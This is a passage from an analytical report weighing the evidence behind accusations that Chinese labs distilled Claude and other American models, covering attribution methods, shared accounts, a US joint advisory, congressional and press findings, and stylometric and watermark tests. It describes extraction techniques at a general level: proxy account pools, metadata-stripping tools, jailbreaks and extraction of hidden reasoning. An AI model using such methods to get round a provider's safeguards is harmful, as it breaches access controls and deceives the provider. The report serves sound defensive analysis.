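Shared payment methods are harder to attribute to coincidence, because strangers rarely pay with the same card. But the whole card number has to match, since the first six to eight digits identify only the issuer and can be the same on thousands of strangers' virtual cards. If a reseller pays for the accounts, even a full match identifies only the reseller, so the shared payments in the DeepSeek campaign aren't enough by themselves to tie it to DeepSeek.

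### From a group of accounts to a company

Investigators often give a group of linked accounts a neutral label before they decide who is behind it. Anthropic uses GTG (Generative Threat Group) numbers. DeepSeek is GTG-16001 and Moonshot is GTG-16002. The distillation cases run up to GTG-16012, but they use only seven of those twelve numbers. Anthropic doesn't explain the gaps. The other five may be groups that it couldn't tie to a company or had some other reason not to discuss.

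In February, Anthropic relied heavily on request metadata, the information that accompanies a prompt, to tie campaigns to companies. It didn't specify which metadata it used. Metadata can include the customer's software version, the time of the request, or a label for the user or project. For instance, a lab's collection program might label each request with the login name of the person who started the job, so that colleagues can see who is using up the allowance. A proxy service would send the request from a different account but might leave the label unchanged.

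If the label matched an unusual username that a senior Moonshot researcher also used on a public code-sharing site, it would be strong evidence, because a reseller has no reason to invent it. A common name would be much weaker evidence, especially after a wide search. If one unrelated account in 10,000 had a name resembling that of a senior employee at one of the labs, a search of 20,000 accounts would find about two by chance. Chance would be hard to blame if several employees' names appeared in the same group of accounts. Anthropic refers to "specific researchers" at DeepSeek and to the "profiles" of senior Moonshot staff, which implies more than one person at each, but it doesn't say how many people or accounts it matched.

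Even a genuine match may not mean that the company ran the campaign. Programmers copy one another's scripts, and a script may keep sending its author's name after the author has changed jobs or published the code. Employees may also use Claude for their own projects. A private project is less likely in Moonshot's case because the staff were senior, and a senior researcher with hundreds of accounts probably has the company's support, or at least its funding.

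Infrastructure indicators are clues from the servers, web domains and software behind the requests. A server that collects Claude's answers and also runs part of a lab's website would strongly link the requests to that lab. But companies rent servers, and Alibaba runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, so any of its cloud customers may be using an address registered to Alibaba. Anthropic cites infrastructure indicators for MiniMax but does not say what they were.

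Anthropic also checked the timing of that campaign against MiniMax's public product roadmap. A lab about to train a coding model needs coding examples first, so its requests should rise some weeks before the release and fall once it has enough. Such a pattern would be evidence of what the requests were for as well as who sent them.

Matches with release dates are easy to find, however, because Chinese labs release models so often. Suppose five labs each release a major model every ten weeks, on unrelated dates. The chance that a campaign happens to end in the two weeks before a particular lab's release is 20 percent. The chance that it does so for at least one of the five labs is

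1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

Timing is therefore a poor way to choose among candidate labs, but a reasonable check when other evidence already points to one. Anthropic seems to have used it that way. The company also detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model, so it was less likely to have fitted its explanation to the release.

Corroboration from other companies is valuable if they reached their conclusions independently. A cloud provider might have a bank transfer or an identity document that Anthropic never saw. But if Anthropic sends the provider a list of addresses marked "Moonshot" and the provider replies that it has seen them too, this confirms only that the addresses were active, not who used them. Anthropic doesn't name its partners or say which of the three February campaigns they corroborated.

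Just Security argues that OpenAI's memo to the House committee corroborates the pattern Anthropic described. In the memo, OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek employees wrote code to obtain American models' outputs. This makes Anthropic's claim about DeepSeek more plausible, but it can't show who was behind any particular Claude account.

### Evidence of purpose

A name or an address identifies who sent a request but seldom shows its purpose. In February, Anthropic relied on the volume, structure and focus of the prompts to establish purpose, saying that these differed from normal use.

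Some labs may have revealed more by using Claude to write code, since Claude has to see part of a program to work on it. If a SenseTime engineer had Claude write distillation software, as Anthropic alleges, the requests probably included folder names, server addresses and the name of the student model. A few such requests could be enough to identify both the company and its purpose. This may be how Anthropic learned that Alibaba was preparing Claude's reasoning for particular versions of Qwen, though it hasn't said so.

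A model's name is weak evidence by itself, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu publish the weights of many of their models. An unrelated start-up that fine-tunes Qwen might also send Claude some code that mentions Qwen throughout. The name of an unreleased version or the address of an internal Alibaba server would be much stronger evidence.

### Accounts that several labs shared

Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator can attribute every exchange on shared accounts to the company that used them most, or try to attribute each one separately. The choice can greatly change the total for each company.

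Suppose labs A, B and C share a pool of accounts that handles 100 million exchanges, of which 80 million come from A, 15 million from B and 5 million from C. Another 20 million from A, 10 million from B and 1 million from C go through other accounts. These numbers are invented.

| Lab (invented example) | True total | Total if A gets the whole pool | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 120 million | +20% |
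| B | 25 million | 10 million | −60% |
| C | 6 million | 1 million | −83% |

The three labs together sent 131 million exchanges under either method. A's total is a fifth too high, which has little effect on how large its campaign appears. But C's campaign looks like a small experiment when it was six times as large.

Anthropic's reported totals are just as uneven. If a tenth of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba came from other labs, Alibaba would still have about 136 million, far more than any other lab. But the misattributed 15 million would exceed DeepSeek's reported total of 12.1 million and be almost 38 times Xiaomi's 400,000. Anthropic's claim that Alibaba ran the largest campaign is therefore much more reliable than any comparison among the smaller ones.

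Anthropic must have been able to tell some of the requests apart, because it knew that DeepSeek and Xiaomi were using the accounts. It may well have left their requests out of Alibaba's total, but it doesn't say whether it did, or how it counted requests with no sign of who sent them. The fixed instruction that Alibaba allegedly added to its requests would make many of them easy to recognize, but an ordinary coding question could have come from any of the three labs.

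### OpenAI's partial attribution

OpenAI tied only a "core cluster" of the July campaign's activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, according to CyberScoop, and did not identify the other operators. It also did not claim that all 15,000 suspicious users were working together.

Several groups could have used the same trick. A reseller might have sold it to different customers, or people might have discovered it separately, as the outside researchers who reported a similar vulnerability in August may have done. CyberScoop does not give the size of the core cluster, which could account for most of the 16,000 requests OpenAI saw on 24 and 25 July, or only a few hundred.

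CyberScoop described the individuals below its headline as "associated with" Moonshot, a loose phrase that could cover an executive, a contractor or perhaps a former employee. But the article's text describes them as "working on behalf of" Moonshot, which implies that the company had asked them to do it. OpenAI called the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", which means that distillation would explain the requests, but other explanations are possible.

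OpenAI's post cites no technical evidence or reasoning for naming Moonshot, CyberScoop reported, and this is the main criticism of it. Anthropic did name the types of evidence behind its February claims, so readers can consider how each type could be misleading. OpenAI's claim is easier to believe because it is more modest, but readers have to take it entirely on trust.

### High confidence and withheld evidence

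Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns to specific labs "with high confidence", a phrase it also used in February and has not defined. The phrase comes from government intelligence work, where it normally describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. Analysts have high confidence when several good sources agree and no other explanation fits the evidence nearly as well.

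Confidence in this sense is separate from probability. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can say with high confidence that it has an even chance of landing heads. High-confidence judgments can still be wrong. In October 2002, a US National Intelligence Estimate expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs, but inspectors found no such active programs after the invasion.

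Security companies have no binding common standard for confidence levels, so one company's "high" may be another's "moderate". Anthropic expresses high confidence about the labs' identities but is often more cautious about what they did with Claude's answers. For example, it writes that Zhipu "likely used these outputs throughout its training pipeline."

In February, Anthropic wrote that it was publishing its findings "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome." The post describes types of evidence but includes no IP addresses, account names or campaign dates that an outsider could check.

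Anthropic has good reasons to withhold some of this evidence. If labels in Moonshot's requests identified the company, Moonshot could remove them as soon as it found out. Publishing a researcher's name could expose the wrong person to harassment and Anthropic to a libel suit. Residential proxy addresses belong to households, many of which don't know a proxy service is using their connection. Industry partners may also have shared their findings on condition that Anthropic keep them private.

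Yet Anthropic did publish indicators for another case in its September report, a network of fake dating apps. They include web domains, a server's IP address and app package names. Anthropic listed only infrastructure it believed the operator controlled. That may explain why the distillation cases have no list, because a lab that rents access through a proxy service controls very little of what Anthropic can see.

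The exception is MiniMax's alleged shell company, which presumably has a website that journalists could investigate if Anthropic named it.

Secrecy also makes a wrong attribution harder to correct. The case for secrecy weakens with time, since operators can no longer use the accounts Anthropic banned before February. Anthropic could probably release some details of those accounts now, or at least show them to an outside expert who agreed to keep them private.

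### What the accused have said

An accused company can deny that its staff used the accounts or trained on the answers. It can also say that it made its progress independently or that everyone distills, but only the denial contradicts the accusers' factual claims. A lab could do most of its own research and still train on some of Claude's answers. Even if distillation is common, that doesn't show whether a particular lab distilled Claude, and it doesn't excuse using false accounts and stolen cards.

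Most of the public replies have come from the Chinese government. In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, Kimi K3. China rejected the accusation and said its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

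The commerce ministry responded to the US agencies on 9 September, saying that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The denial is very general, and a ministry wouldn't necessarily know what a private company's researchers had done with Claude.

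Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers also objected to the accusation about Kimi K3. They pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, and some highlighted the model's technical innovations. These are reasonable objections to the strength of the case, but they don't rule out distillation, because people outside Moonshot can't know which accounts its staff used and an innovative model can still have been trained on another model's answers.

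The companies have said little about the facts in the press accounts. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment before CyberScoop published a story about Kimi K3, and Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's June letter. In *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) included no response from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax to the February accusations and did not say whether Fortune had asked for one.

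Such silence is weak evidence of guilt. A lab that used Claude only for programming would still have violated Anthropic's regional ban, so it might have to admit that violation to deny distillation. A specific denial is also difficult, because a lab such as DeepSeek can't show that a researcher had nothing to do with an account if Anthropic identifies neither.

In a lawsuit in an American court, each side could demand the other's evidence and challenge it. Lichtenberg noted that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits against the three labs when it made its first accusations in February.

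## What government agencies and reporters add to the companies' claims

Outside confirmation could make up for some of the evidence the developers withhold, but only if the outside source has its own evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic names the wrong lab in one case out of ten, and that an agency with separate evidence would wrongly confirm one in five of those mistakes. Both would then be wrong in one case out of fifty. If the agency had copied Anthropic's list, both would be wrong in one case out of ten.

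### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed government accusation so far. They wrote that six Chinese companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models since at least late 2024, and listed the models each company had used. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so it could have information about Chinese labs that no AI developer can see.

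Some of the advisory is not new. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an analysis on a cybersecurity news site, the agencies cite industry disclosures for the proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts. The agencies also repeat Anthropic's February report that MiniMax moved its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Their starting date of late 2024 fits what Microsoft's researchers had reportedly seen on OpenAI's API.

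The agencies also gave details that the developers had not published. None of the main disclosures before 8 September had named StepFun or Zhipu. The agencies say StepFun got its access through pools of employee accounts and spread sessions across them. According to SecureWorld, they also describe central software that routes each request partly by price, and tools that automatically remove identifying metadata. A developer sees only the requests that reach it, so the description of the labs' software suggests a source closer to the labs, though an analyst could have inferred some of it from traffic patterns.

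But companies can give the government information privately. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing indicators with the authorities, and it published its own accusation against Zhipu two days after the advisory. The agencies say that Zhipu distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic similarly says that Zhipu harvested reasoning from Opus 4.8 and used another American developer's model. The agencies may well have got their information about Zhipu from Anthropic, OpenAI or both.

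The agencies' list shares five names with the one Anthropic was about to publish, but only the agencies named StepFun, and only Anthropic named Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies therefore didn't simply copy Anthropic's list. Their omission of Xiaomi and SenseTime is weak evidence in those companies' favor, because Anthropic attributed relatively little traffic to Xiaomi and gave no count for SenseTime.

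The advisory does little to confirm Anthropic's counts. Its entry on Alibaba covers late 2025, before either of the periods for which Anthropic has published a total for that company. Its overall figures, "millions" of exchanges and "billions" of tokens for six companies over nearly two years, also fit poorly with the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in three months, which would probably come to hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. They seem much closer to Anthropic's February total of 16 million. The agencies may have worked from older figures or chosen vague words deliberately.

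### Teachers released after their students

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the twelve, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" were available by then. Developers released most of the others too late for the original R1 and V3, though some could have contributed to later versions:

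| American model on DeepSeek's list | Public release | First DeepSeek version it could plausibly have helped train |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, if DeepSeek used it within 16 days |
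| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, if DeepSeek used it within 14 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The later versions support only part of the statement. "Mid-2025" might include Grok 4, which was released in July, but GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 came out in August and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. None of these four models could have contributed to any version of R1, because DeepSeek released the last version in May.

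If the agencies meant "late 2025" and used "V3" for the whole series through V3.2, the dates would fit V3. Perhaps someone shortened a longer, more accurate account. But government specialists know the difference between these versions. When NIST, the US standards agency, announced its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, it listed R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 separately.

The list also omits OpenAI's o1. The agencies say DeepSeek wanted reasoning abilities for R1, and o1 was OpenAI's main reasoning model when DeepSeek was building it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o didn't produce long hidden reasoning as o1 did. DeepSeek could still have used their answers as other kinds of training data, but the advisory gives little support for the best-known accusation against the company, that it built the original R1 by distilling OpenAI's reasoning.

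The entry on MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies say the company used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve M2. But MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so only a later version such as M2.1 could have benefited. The agencies also say Moonshot distilled GPT-3 in a campaign they date from at least mid-2025, but OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 models from its API in January 2024. OpenAI never had a model named "GPT-4 Nano", though it did have one named GPT-4.1 nano.

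These errors don't rule out the campaigns, but they suggest that nobody checked the lists carefully against public release dates. A model's presence on a list is therefore rather weak evidence that the lab distilled that model.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report for V3 states that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, including those on data. News stories often dropped that qualification. Buying the data would have added little. At GPT-4o's late-2024 price of $10 per million output tokens, five billion tokens of answers would have cost $50,000, less than 1 percent of $5.6 million. The agencies may mean what it would have cost DeepSeek to produce equally good data itself, but they don't estimate that cost.

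### An open model on Moonshot's list

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, the open model on Moonshot's list, under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone run, modify and sell the model and has no clause against training a competitor on its outputs. If Moonshot downloaded the weights and ran them on its own machines, it didn't need an account or violate a regional ban.

The entry doesn't belong on a list of malicious distillation, but it is a clue to the agencies' sources. OpenAI can't see what people do with a model on their own computers, so if Moonshot ran gpt-oss-20b on its own machines, the agencies must have learned of it from a source other than OpenAI's logs, such as a Moonshot document, an employee or intercepted messages. If Moonshot reached the model through an aggregator, the aggregator could have told the agencies.

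Some abilities on DeepSeek's list have names that American developers don't normally use, such as "API rule-driven tasks" and "Functional creation optimization". They read like labels from an internal spreadsheet, possibly translated. This is only a guess, but if the agencies did obtain a lab's own records, they may have much better evidence than the published text suggests. Such records could also explain the mistakes about R1 and V3, if an analyst took a list of teacher models from them without the dates.

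### Awareness, encouragement and direction

The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". In standard US intelligence usage, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent. SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence that the Chinese government directed the campaigns, and that they infer it was aware of them.

The claim that the Chinese government knew about the distillation is weak by 2026, because any official in Beijing could have read Anthropic's accusation in February. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, cites three people who said that US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July. A US official said the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to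 acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments. It would be more significant if the Chinese government had known about DeepSeek's activity in late 2024, but the agencies do not specify whether it knew then or only by 2026.

Others describe a much larger role for the state. Mahmood told Congress of a "state-backed campaign", although his testimony came five months before the advisory. CyberScoop summarized the agencies' position as tacit encouragement without direction. So far, Chinese government documents fit that description best. AsiaOne reported that the documents encourage distillation in general, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instructions for companies to distill American models.

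The agencies also infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the labs' development. Scale alone can't support this, because DeepSeek trained the V3 base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of that. A small amount of good data can matter a lot in post-training, as the experiments with a few thousand examples show. But to call distillation the core, the agencies would need to know what else the labs used and how much worse their models would have been without the American outputs.

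### Kratsios's memo and the accusation about Kimi K3

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in his memo of 23 April of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and of jailbreaks that exposed proprietary information, but he did not identify any company. Anthropic had published its figure of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts two months earlier, so Kratsios may have been referring to the same accounts. The White House did not respond to a security magazine's request for more details, according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

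Kratsios promised to share information about distillation attempts with American companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Lawfare, a national security law site, found these commitments underwhelming. Sharing information would be more useful if the government knew something the companies did not. Otherwise, the government would mainly pass one company's findings to another.

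The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Anthropic had accused the same three companies in February, so the department likely relied on Anthropic's list rather than identifying them independently.

Kratsios later made a more specific accusation, which doesn't match what Anthropic has published. He said Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, and the agencies repeated in September that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. The News International dated the administration's accusation about K3 to July, while CyberScoop dated Kratsios's accusation to June and referred only to Moonshot's "own models".

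According to the blog Virtual Uncle, Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and a government ban followed on 12 June. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had placed Fable 5 under export controls and that Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone. Access had returned by early September, when CyberScoop described Fable 5 as Anthropic's most advanced commercially available model.

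If Moonshot had finished K3 by the time of a July accusation, it had less than eight weeks to collect data from Fable 5 and train on it, and Fable 5 was unavailable for part of that time. A June accusation would leave at most three weeks. Either period is too short for Fable 5 to have shaped K3's pretraining, which takes months for a large model. But it is long enough for post-training, since a lab can fine-tune a finished base model on a few thousand examples in hours.

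The three days before the shutdown could have been enough to collect useful data. From May to July, Anthropic attributed an average of about 250,000 exchanges a day to Moonshot. At that rate, three days would yield about 750,000 exchanges, nearly as many as the worked solutions DeepSeek used for its small R1 models. MiniMax allegedly moved half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day, so Moonshot could presumably have switched as quickly.

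The accusation is therefore consistent with the timing, but Anthropic's September report gives it little support, because the only such case in it was apparently Zhipu's. Anthropic had good reason to mention a successful campaign by Moonshot, though embarrassment about its newest safeguards may have kept it from doing so.

The mismatch may come from different ways of counting. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it redirected requests that looked like distillation to Opus 4.8. If the agencies counted requests addressed to Fable 5, while Anthropic counted by the model that answered, both could be describing the same traffic. It is also possible that Moonshot bought Fable 5 transcripts from a reseller, that the agencies have intelligence from inside Moonshot, or that the agencies are wrong. The disagreement suggests that the government was not just repeating Anthropic's account, but it doesn't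 make the government's version more accurate.

### What congressional investigators found

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published an investigation a week before Kratsios's memo, ASIS reported. Its investigators examined open-source "relay" tools, which intercept and reroute requests to AI models. Programmers had copied and modified two of the public code repositories about 11,000 times. According to the report, operators used such tools to serve customers including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, and Peking and Tsinghua universities.

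The committee also looked at Taobao, a shopping site that Alibaba owns. Vendors there openly resold accounts and sold access to copies of the chatbots' websites. Claude appeared to be the most popular target, and the top Claude listings showed 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases at a fraction of Anthropic's price.

Outsiders can check much of this without Anthropic's help by looking at the repositories and shop listings, which are good independent evidence that the grey market exists and is large. But most of the buyers probably just wanted a cheap chatbot or coding tool, and a Taobao purchase doesn't show whether the buyer used Claude for training. The customers' names are more informative, although Alibaba has tens of thousands of employees who might want Claude for ordinary programming. This evidence is not enough to support the committee's conclusion that the conduct is "strategically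 directed".

Other congressional evidence can be traced to the developers. In his testimony, Mahmood cites a 2025 House report that found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation to create R1, and he says that independent reporting corroborated these claims. His footnote gives two articles from January 2025. Judging by their headlines, both report an accusation but do not confirm it. The Wall Street Journal article is about OpenAI investigating whether DeepSeek had used its models, and the Fortune article is about the White House's AI adviser saying that it had.

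Mahmood also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the developers' logs. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a fairly steady gap, averaging about seven months since 2023 according to the research group Epoch AI. He argues that copying would naturally produce such a regular pattern, and that independent innovation would be highly unlikely to.

A steady gap could have other causes, however. Chinese labs read the same published research, hire from the same pool of scientists, and see what is possible from each American release. They also have fewer chips, which could keep them behind by a roughly constant amount. The average begins in 2023, at least a year before the earliest campaign in the agencies' advisory. If Chinese labs were already about seven months behind before these campaigns, something else must explain much of the pattern, unless earlier distillation went unnoticed.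 Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

### What reporters found

In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* described Chinese labs as a growing group of customers for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship from early September, and named DeepSeek and Moonshot. How much this report adds to OpenAI's own claims depends on its sources. Staff at the Chinese labs would know directly what their teams did with Astra and would be independent of OpenAI, while people at OpenAI would be repeating what the company also tells Congress.

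The claim is plausible in either case. OpenAI found in its own tests that attackers could often extract earlier reasoning from Astra under its original defenses, and a lab that wants the best available teacher model would naturally try the newest strong one. But plausibility is weak evidence, and "customers" could also include engineers who use Astra to write software.

In an investigation published on 17 November and carried by AsiaOne, Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. The records describe researchers using American models to answer questions and write code, companies building software to automate the process, and specialist workers preparing training material.

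In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to organize such teams.

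The third paper is the most important for the accusations. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. Fourteen months later, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of distilling Claude on a huge scale. The paper is strong evidence that people at Alibaba had already trained Qwen models on an American company's outputs, because the researchers reported it themselves and had no reason to help Anthropic.

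Still, the paper concerns OpenAI's models, and its authors published what they had done, while the alleged campaign against Claude involved fraudulent accounts and secrecy. The research may have broken OpenAI's terms, but that isn't evidence about Anthropic's accounts. The Shanghai experiment also used only 10,750 examples, about one fourteen-thousandth of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba.

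A review of public documents tends to find this kind of work because journals and colleagues expect academics to describe their methods. A company that is hiding its accounts won't describe them in a patent. Reuters could therefore confirm that distillation of American models is common and fairly open in Chinese research, but not how many exchanges any lab collected from Claude.

In August, Reuters had published a similar review of more than 80 papers and patents, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026). It found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems. Distillation of American models therefore extends beyond the companies that Anthropic and the agencies named, and a developer who finds signs of training in a group of Chinese accounts can't assume that a commercial lab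 was responsible.

The most useful evidence in the November story may be a disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, calling distillation only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. They did not deny that the developers distill, and people who know these companies apparently consider the practice ordinary, though the two may have been including distillation from the labs' own or open models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays once for an American model's answer to a hard question and can then reuse it for training.

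### What the accusers stand to gain

Competition with cheaper Chinese models gives the developers a reason to publish such accusations, but the government has its own reasons. According to SecureWorld, the advisory refers to two White House memoranda, one of them specifically about adversarial distillation, which suggests that the advisory is part of a wider policy effort. In his memo, Kratsios also warned that distillers could undo mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", language from the administration's campaign against what it calls woke AI.

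The government's message about Chinese AI has changed with its purpose. In NIST's announcement of its 2025 tests, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American AI "dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", which encouraged customers to buy American models. A year later, the agencies supported action against Chinese companies by warning that distillation threatened American leadership. Both statements could have been true when officials made them, since Chinese models improved in between.

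Axios noted that the April memo could complicate President Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing, so the White House had some reason to wait, but it may also have wanted something to bargain with. The Reuters investigation appeared the day after Washington announced further limits on chip sales to China and the day before Trump and Xi Jinping expected to meet at a summit. Sources in both governments therefore had a reason to talk to reporters that week.

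Evidence of distillation can also support either stricter chip controls or the view that the controls don't work. Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for controls, partly because large-scale distillation needs chips. AsiaOne reports a concern that distillation could undercut the controls by letting Chinese developers draw on abilities that American companies built with better hardware.

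These interests explain why an accuser publishes a claim, but they are poor evidence about whether it is true, because a company that loses customers to a distiller has as much reason to report a real campaign as to exaggerate a doubtful one. CyberScoop points out that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organizations over their own training data. The lawsuits make the companies' complaints look hypocritical to many people, but they aren't evidence about who controlled an account in Singapore.

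The accusers' interests are more likely to affect the many judgments they don't explain. An investigator has to decide whether an ambiguous coding request counts as distillation, whether a shared account belongs to Alibaba or Xiaomi, and which examples to put in the report. Someone who expects to find a large campaign may decide most close cases the same way without writing anything they know to be false.

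Moonshot and DeepSeek also have reason to minimize what they owe to American models, and Beijing has reason to call the accusations groundless. Statements that go against a speaker's interest therefore deserve extra weight. Anthropic admitted that distillers had been paying customers, even though this raises the question of why it took so long to refuse them. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned in November 2024, before the dispute over R1, that relying too much on distillation could stifle original innovation and leave developers dependent on more advanced companies. They had little to gain at the time from supporting an American complaint.

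## What tests on the accused labs' models could show

Several of the accused labs, including Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights of some of their models. Anyone with enough computing power can download one and look for signs that it was trained on another model's outputs, without seeing Anthropic's logs or the lab's training data. Anthropic's attributions start from traffic, while these tests start from the finished model, so a mistake in one is unlikely to cause the same mistake in the other.

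### Comparing how models write

If Kimi learned from Claude, its text should resemble Claude's more than other models' text does, but simple measures of resemblance barely detect this. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) scored student models' text on how closely its wording and meaning matched each possible teacher's. The scores separated the right teacher from the others with an average AUC of 0.52, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means no mistakes.

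Strong language models are better at this. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 labs write 2,542 stories, news articles and op-eds, and asked five models, four of which had also written some of the texts, to say which lab's model had written each one. The best of the five, Claude Fable 5.2, was almost always right about texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its answers for some of the accused labs' models were:

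| Model | Released (2026) | Lab that Fable 5.2 named for most texts | Texts attributed to the right lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January | Moonshot | 93% |
| Kimi K2.6 | April | Moonshot | 77% |
| Kimi K3 | July | Anthropic | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Anthropic | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | April | Alibaba | 89% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | September | OpenAI | 0% |
| MiniMax M3 | June | OpenAI | 0% |

The change at Moonshot fits Anthropic's account that the lab harvested Claude's outputs from May to July. But Fable 5.2's training data ends in June and included nothing from Kimi K3, and a model that can't identify who wrote a text may name a famous lab instead. When Fable 5.2 named Anthropic, it was right only 51 percent of the time.

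Desai and colleagues think such guessing explains most of the cases in which an open model's text passed for Claude's. They make an exception for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose resemblance to Claude looks real. The detecting models identified particular habits of Claude's, such as dry wit, far more often in these two models' texts than in those of earlier Kimi and GLM models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also attributed nearly all of the two models' texts to Claude, and a separate statistical comparison of style found the same shift.

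The results for Alibaba fit Anthropic's account less well. Anthropic says Alibaba ran by far the largest campaign and trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on Claude's reasoning, yet Fable 5.2 had little trouble recognizing Qwen3.6 27B as Alibaba's. The result is compatible with Anthropic's claim. Alibaba may have used the data mainly for other models in the series, or Qwen3.6 27B may have learned to fix bugs from Claude without changing how it writes stories. A test of prose can therefore miss the distillation of agentic coding, the skill the labs allegedly wanted most.

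According to Thairath Online, researchers reported in August 2026 that the hidden reasoning of some Chinese and US models was notably similar, but they did not conclude that distillation had occurred.

Two models can resemble each other without one having learned directly from the other. Text from Claude and ChatGPT is widespread on the web, so any lab that trains on recent web pages will pick up some of it. Labs also use the same public datasets. The Reuters review carried by AsiaOne found that Chinese academics openly build training sets from American models' answers, and a company can reuse one of these sets without an OpenAI account.

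A model can also resemble Claude even if its developer never sent Anthropic a request. If lab A publishes a model trained on Claude's answers, and lab B trains on that model's answers, B's model may sound like Claude too. Resemblance also does not show who learned from whom. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models.

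### Marks that a student inherits

A developer can avoid some of these problems by marking its model's text before anyone collects it. In a common scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary into marked and unmarked tokens anew at each position, based on the tokens just before it. The teacher then chooses marked tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. When describing the ten bakeries, for example, it could write that sales "fell" or "dropped". If the key marks "fell" after "sales", the teacher uses "fell" a little more often, and no reader would notice.

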